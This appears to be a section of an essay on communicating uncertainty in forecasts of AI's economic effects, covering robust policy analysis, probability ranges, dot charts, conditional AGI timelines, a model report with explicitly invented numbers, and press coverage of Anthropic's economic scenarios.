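Scenarios can help governments even when nobody knows how likely each one is. In the early 1980s, countries were deadlocked over limits on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals that damage the ozone layer. In 1984 a scientific assessment compared several models of the atmosphere under the same simple emissions scenarios. If CFC emissions stayed constant, the models showed little ozone loss under a wide range of assumptions about other gases. If emissions grew by more than about 1 percent a year, the losses were large. According to the Climate Change Science Program, these results helped persuade opponents to accept limits, and in 1987 the Montreal Protocol cut CFCs by half.

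Forecasts of CFC emissions didn't need probabilities, because governments could decide whether emissions grew. Governments have less control over AI. Peter McCrory, one of the economists behind the Anthropic scenarios, told Axios that people have some "agency over which future is likely to materialize". People can choose how to regulate and adopt AI, but no government can decide whether a new training method will work. A forecaster can give probabilities for what a government can't control without assigning any to the government's own choices.

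Lempert and colleagues recommend starting from the available policies instead of the forecast. Analysts test each policy in many possible futures, look for a robust one, meaning one that does reasonably well in most of them, and then describe the futures in which it fails. A robust policy need not be the best in any single future.

Suppose a ministry is considering insurance for workers who lose their jobs to AI. It can do nothing, prepare the law and the payment system, or launch the full scheme now. The table gives invented costs in billions of dollars, including the damage from unemployment.

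| Policy | Cost if growth stays ordinary | Cost if growth is explosive |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 100 |
| Prepare the scheme | 2 | 42 |
| Launch it now | 10 | 30 |

If *p* is the probability of explosive growth, the expected costs are 100*p*, 2 + 40*p* and 10 + 20*p*. Preparing the scheme has the lowest expected cost whenever *p* is between 3.3 and 40 percent. The middle half of the economists Karger and colleagues surveyed gave rapid AI progress a probability of between 6.7 and 20 percent. If these economists all expected rapid progress to bring explosive growth, they could agree to prepare the scheme without agreeing on the probability.

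Analysts can also use the method to learn more from simulations like Sytsma's. They could sort Sytsma's thousand runs into those where a policy works and those where it fails, and see which inputs the failures share. If the insurance scheme failed mainly when computing was cheap, the ministry would know to watch the price of computing.

Lempert and colleagues acknowledge that analysts using this method still have to judge which futures and policies to include, and that a critic should ask what they left out. If analysts include a future in which AI kills most people whatever the government does, no policy does well in every future, but if they exclude it, they have treated it as too unlikely to matter. They therefore still need a rough idea of the odds.

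### Ranges of probability, with reasons

A forecaster can give probabilities without making them more precise than the evidence supports. *Dealing with uncertainties in environmental burden of disease assessment* describes a scale of precision proposed by the climate researcher James Risbey and colleagues. The scale runs from full probability distributions, for quantities with well-defended evidence, down to percentile bounds and then first-order estimates.

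Different parts of an AI forecast belong at different points on this scale. More than a century of data supports a full distribution for growth in an ordinary economy. The probability of explosive growth is based on models and surveys that give different estimates, so a range such as 7 to 20 percent reflects the evidence better than a single figure. An AI catastrophe has no past cases, so the evidence may support only an order of magnitude for its probability.

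A range for a regime's weight implies ranges for other results. In the worked example, a weight of 7 to 20 percent means a 7 to 19 percent chance of growth above 10 percent.

The forecaster should explain what the ends of such a range mean. They might mark the middle half of a panel's answers, or the lowest and highest values she considers defensible. She should give her reasons for both ends. For instance, the low end might be 7 percent because adoption could be as slow as it was for electricity, and the high end 20 percent because AI could soon automate its own research. She should still publish one central probability, because a ministry weighing costs can't use a range alone.

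### How official bodies do it

The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which advises the European Union on food risks, asks its scientists to state their uncertainty. Some officials object that they want to hear only whether a food is safe. *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis* explains that scientists can give these officials a plain yes or no if the officials define how certain "safe" must be. A finance ministry could likewise decide in advance to prepare for any regime with a probability above, say, 5 percent.

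Central banks have more experience with growth forecasts. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* found that official statistics in Britain included little information about uncertainty, and did not present it very prominently, despite the Bank of England's strong example. The Bank's fan charts surround a central forecast with shaded bands that widen over time. The Bank builds each fan from halves of two bell curves with different widths, so the fan can be lopsided but always has a single peak.

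In 2024 Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, reviewed the Bank of England's forecasting and recommended that it drop its fan charts and publish alternative scenarios alongside its central forecast. The Bank's May 2025 Monetary Policy Report included two such scenarios, one with weaker demand and one with more persistent inflation.

For AI, scenarios have a clear advantage over a fan chart, because each can have its own mechanism. But a fan chart shows how likely each band is. A bank that replaced its fan chart with scenarios for ordinary and explosive growth would need to give each one a probability, or readers would know less about the odds than before.

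### What readers make of words, ranges and charts

The IPCC expresses many of its conclusions in words with fixed meanings. "Very likely", for example, means a probability of at least 90 percent. In 2009 the psychologist David Budescu and colleagues asked 223 volunteers to read sentences from an IPCC report and say what probability they thought each one expressed. Their answers were generally closer to 50 percent than the IPCC intended, even when they could look up the definitions. Putting the numerical range next to the words brought their answers closer to the intended meaning.

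This is a particular problem for rare events, because readers who shift their interpretation towards 50 percent will overestimate them. The terms are also too broad for risks this small. "Very unlikely" covers 0 to 10 percent, so it describes both the superforecasters' 0.38 percent chance of extinction by AI and the experts' 3 percent. Numbers have problems too, since the public's estimates of this risk were vastly higher when given as percentages than as odds. A report should therefore give small probabilities both ways, as in "3 percent, or about 1 in 33".

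Officials sometimes fear that admitting uncertainty will make the public trust them less. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles et al., 2020) tested this in five experiments with 5,780 participants. In one experiment, participants read that 1,484,000 people in Britain were unemployed. Some saw only that figure, some also saw a range around it, and others read that the true number could be "somewhat higher or lower". Across the experiments, numerical ranges reduced trust only slightly, and less than vague wording did.

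The same experiment shows why a range needs a percentage. The original range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, was a 95 percent interval. The researchers halved its width to suggest less uncertainty and doubled it to suggest more. But the three ranges could all describe the same bell curve, with a standard deviation of about 36,000. The narrow range would be its 68 percent interval, approximately, and the wide one its 99.99 percent interval. A reader who sees a wide range without a percentage can't tell whether the forecaster is less certain or is using a higher percentage.

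In 2016 Matthew Kay and colleagues tested displays of bus arrival times and found that people estimated probabilities more consistently when a chart showed possible arrivals as separate dots instead of a smooth curve. People can count dots, but they have to judge the area under a curve by eye.

None of these experiments used a forecast with two peaks. Budescu's volunteers read single probabilities, and the unemployment and bus forecasts each had one peak. The evidence supports printing numbers next to words and drawing countable dots, but readers may still misunderstand the valley between two peaks. Researchers could test this by showing the worked example to one group as a range and to another as dots, then asking both how likely growth between 6 and 11 percent is, which in the example is about 2 percent.

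### When the median leaves out part of the forecast

Conditional forecasts are easy to misread. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey on AI timelines, the median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the expert panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. The median date of 2050 applies only if they do.

A headline might say that experts expect AGI by 2050, or that they give it a 50 percent chance by then. But the date applies only to the 80 percent of futures in which AGI arrives before 2100. The overall chance by 2050 is about

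$$0.80 \times 0.50 = 0.40$$

or 40 percent. This is approximate, because both figures are group medians.

Because the experts gave AGI an 80 percent chance of arriving before 2100, the overall chance reaches 50 percent only when the chance conditional on arrival before 2100 reaches 62.5 percent (0.50 / 0.80). That happens some time after 2050. If the experts had given AGI only a 40 percent chance before 2100, the overall forecast would have no median date this century, although the conditional median could still be 2050.

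A chart can prevent the mistake by plotting the overall probability that AGI has arrived by each year. The curve would pass through 40 percent in 2050 and reach 80 percent in 2100, leaving a visible gap of 20 points below 100 percent.

### A model report

The worked example gives ordinary growth a weight of 86 percent and explosive growth 14 percent. Suppose a panel of 20 forecasters agrees with its growth curves but adds a 3 percent chance of catastrophe. Taking those 3 points proportionally from both regimes leaves ordinary growth at 83 percent and explosive growth still at 14 percent, after rounding.

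All the numbers in this model report are invented. It begins with definitions.

| Term | Definition |
|---|---|
| Quantity | Average annual growth of real US GDP from 2035 to 2039 |
| Catastrophe | AI causes the death of more than 10 percent of humanity within five years, before 2040 |
| Explosive growth | No catastrophe, and by 2035 machines do more than 90 percent of the work that people did in 2026 |
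| Ordinary growth | Every other future |

The definitions don't overlap, and together they cover every possibility. "Catastrophe" is narrower than some readers might expect, because a permanent loss of human control without mass deaths would count as explosive or ordinary growth. A panel that cares about that outcome should give it a separate probability.

The report then gives each regime's weight, the panel's disagreement about it, and the growth that the panel expects if the regime occurs.

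| Regime | Average probability | Middle ten of the 20 answers | 80 percent interval for growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary growth | 83% | 75–92% | 0.6 to 4.4% |
| Explosive growth | 14% | 7–20% | 11.2 to 18.8% |
| Catastrophe | 3%, or about 1 in 33 | 1–5% | none given |

The individual answers for explosive growth run from 1 to 40 percent. People at the low end expect firms to adopt AI slowly, while those at the high end expect AI to automate its own research soon.

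Many readers care about a particular threshold, so the next table combines the regimes. The last column shows how the results change as the weight on explosive growth varies across the middle ten answers, with the chance of catastrophe held at 3 percent. Futures with a catastrophe don't count towards any row.

| Average growth, 2035–39 | Probability | If explosive growth has a weight of 7 to 20% |
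|---|---|---|
| Below zero | 4% | 4% |
| Above 5% | 18% | 11–24% |
| Between 6 and 11% | 2% | 1.5–2.6% |
| Above 10% | 13% | 7–19% |
| Above 15% | 7% | 3.5–10% |

Finally, the report explains what evidence would change the panel's forecast. Suppose the panel thinks AI has a 60 percent chance of doing most AI research without human help by 2028 if the future is explosive or catastrophic, and 10 percent if it is ordinary. If AI reaches that point by 2028, the probability of explosive growth rises from 14 to 45 percent and that of catastrophe from 3 to 10 percent. If it doesn't, they fall to about 7 and 1.5 percent.

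The whole forecast also fits in two sentences: "We see an 83 percent chance that the economy stays on an ordinary path, growing roughly 1 to 4 percent a year. We see a 14 percent chance of explosive growth, at roughly 11 to 19 percent a year, and a 3 percent chance that AI kills more than a tenth of humanity."

A conventional summary would be "0.7 to 13.3 percent", the 10th and 90th percentiles of growth if no catastrophe occurs. This range omits the chance of catastrophe and doesn't determine the chance of growth above 5 percent. That chance is 18 percent in the two-peaked forecast but would be 31 percent in the single-peaked lognormal forecast with the same 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles. A ministry that worries about overheating or an electricity shortage at 5 percent growth needs to know whether the chance is 18 or 31 percent.

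### Drawing the forecast

A chart of this forecast could stack 100 dots, each standing for a 1 percent chance, above a horizontal axis of growth rates divided into bands 2.5 percentage points wide.

| Growth band | Dots |
|---|---|
| Below 0% | 4 |
| 0 to 2.5% | 38 |
| 2.5 to 5% | 38 |
| 5 to 7.5% | 4 |
| 7.5 to 10% | 0 |
| 10 to 12.5% | 2 |
| 12.5 to 15% | 4 |
| 15 to 17.5% | 4 |
| 17.5 to 20% | 2 |
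| Above 20% | 1 |
| Catastrophe, in a separate box | 3 |

The catastrophe dots need their own box because they can't be plotted on an axis of growth rates. Drawing them at zero would repeat the mistake of the Dallas Fed's purple line. The chart should include a note that the empty band has a probability of 0.6 percent, not zero.

The width of the bands affects how clearly the valley shows. With bands of 5 points, it would almost disappear, because the stack from 5 to 10 percent would have 5 dots and the next two would have 6 each. The plot also needs more dots in total to show rare outcomes. A catastrophe with a probability of 0.38 percent would get no dots out of 100 but about 4 out of 1,000.

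A second, smaller chart should show the weight each of the 20 forecasters gave to explosive growth, with one dot per person. Otherwise a reader could think that everyone on the panel gave 14 percent.

For readers who want to see the economy's path over time, a chart can show a separate fan for each of the two growth regimes, with the regime's probability printed beside it. The space between the fans should stay blank, and the chance of catastrophe should be given in words. A highest-density region can mark the likely values, but if it leaves out the explosive regime, that regime's probability should appear with it.

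### How the press reported Anthropic's scenarios

Readers can overlook the caveats on an extreme scenario even when its writers state them clearly. In 2002 an office in the US Department of Defense asked consultants for a scenario of abrupt climate change. They described a sudden cooling that created 400 million migrants by 2020, and acknowledged that the scenario stretched the limits of plausibility. In early 2004, shortly after Fortune had described the published report, the London Observer claimed to have obtained it secretly. Other newspapers then suggested that the government had suppressed a call for urgent action. The Climate Change Science Program recommends publishing extreme scenarios together with several moderate ones, and saying "loudly and consistently" that the extreme ones have a different status.

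Anthropic's economists published moderate scenarios and wrote in the introduction that the scenarios are not predictions and have no probabilities. Axios reported the main results for all three scenarios, compared each GDP figure with the path without AI, and listed what the model omits, including catastrophic risks and recessions. It quoted McCrory's remark that the scenarios are "not predetermined" but didn't mention that they have no probabilities.

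In *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy*, Nolan (2026) tells readers that Anthropic isn't saying which future is more likely. She then makes that judgment herself, as Schneider predicted someone would, and concludes that current data point to a slower version of the internet age. She cites Ramp's AI Index, which tracks companies' spending on AI tools and showed adoption rising by only 0.4 percentage points in August 2026. She may prove right, but the evidence is weak. Korinek and colleagues note that small effects so far fit both a modest future and the beginning of an extreme one, and their scenarios hardly diverge before 2028.

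Nolan also describes growth in the extreme scenario as 15 percent a year, "doubling the size of the economy every four and a half years". At 15 percent, doubling takes about five years. More importantly, the 15 percent figure applies only to 2030, and growth in the model couldn't stay that high for long. A label such as "growth in 2030 alone" on every chart and table would make readers less likely to mistake the figure for a sustained rate.

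Accurate reports can seem to disagree when they give shares of different totals. Axios writes that AI performs nearly a third of the economy's work in the extreme scenario, while the paper's summary gives the figure as almost half of cognitive work. Both are correct because cognitive occupations employ 62 percent of workers, so 30 percent of all work is about 48 percent of cognitive work.

Nolan balances the scenarios with objections from the economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas, who dismiss predictions of double-digit growth in the next decade. Moll lists five things that would all have to go right, including unusually fast adoption and AI that improves itself. In Nolan's account, Moll doesn't say how likely each one is, and the chance of all five could vary widely. If each condition had a 60 percent chance given the earlier ones, the chance of all five would be 8 percent. At 80 percent each,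 it would be 33 percent.

Calling an outcome a "tail risk" also leaves readers to guess its probability. Axios' *The AI doom-and-gloom scenario captivating Wall Street* reports that the Citrini essay was written in the hope of preparing readers for "left tail risks". The social media post that launched the essay had 19 million views in a day. Some readers may have taken "tail" to mean 1 in 10 and others 1 in 1,000, and an investor would respond very differently to those odds.
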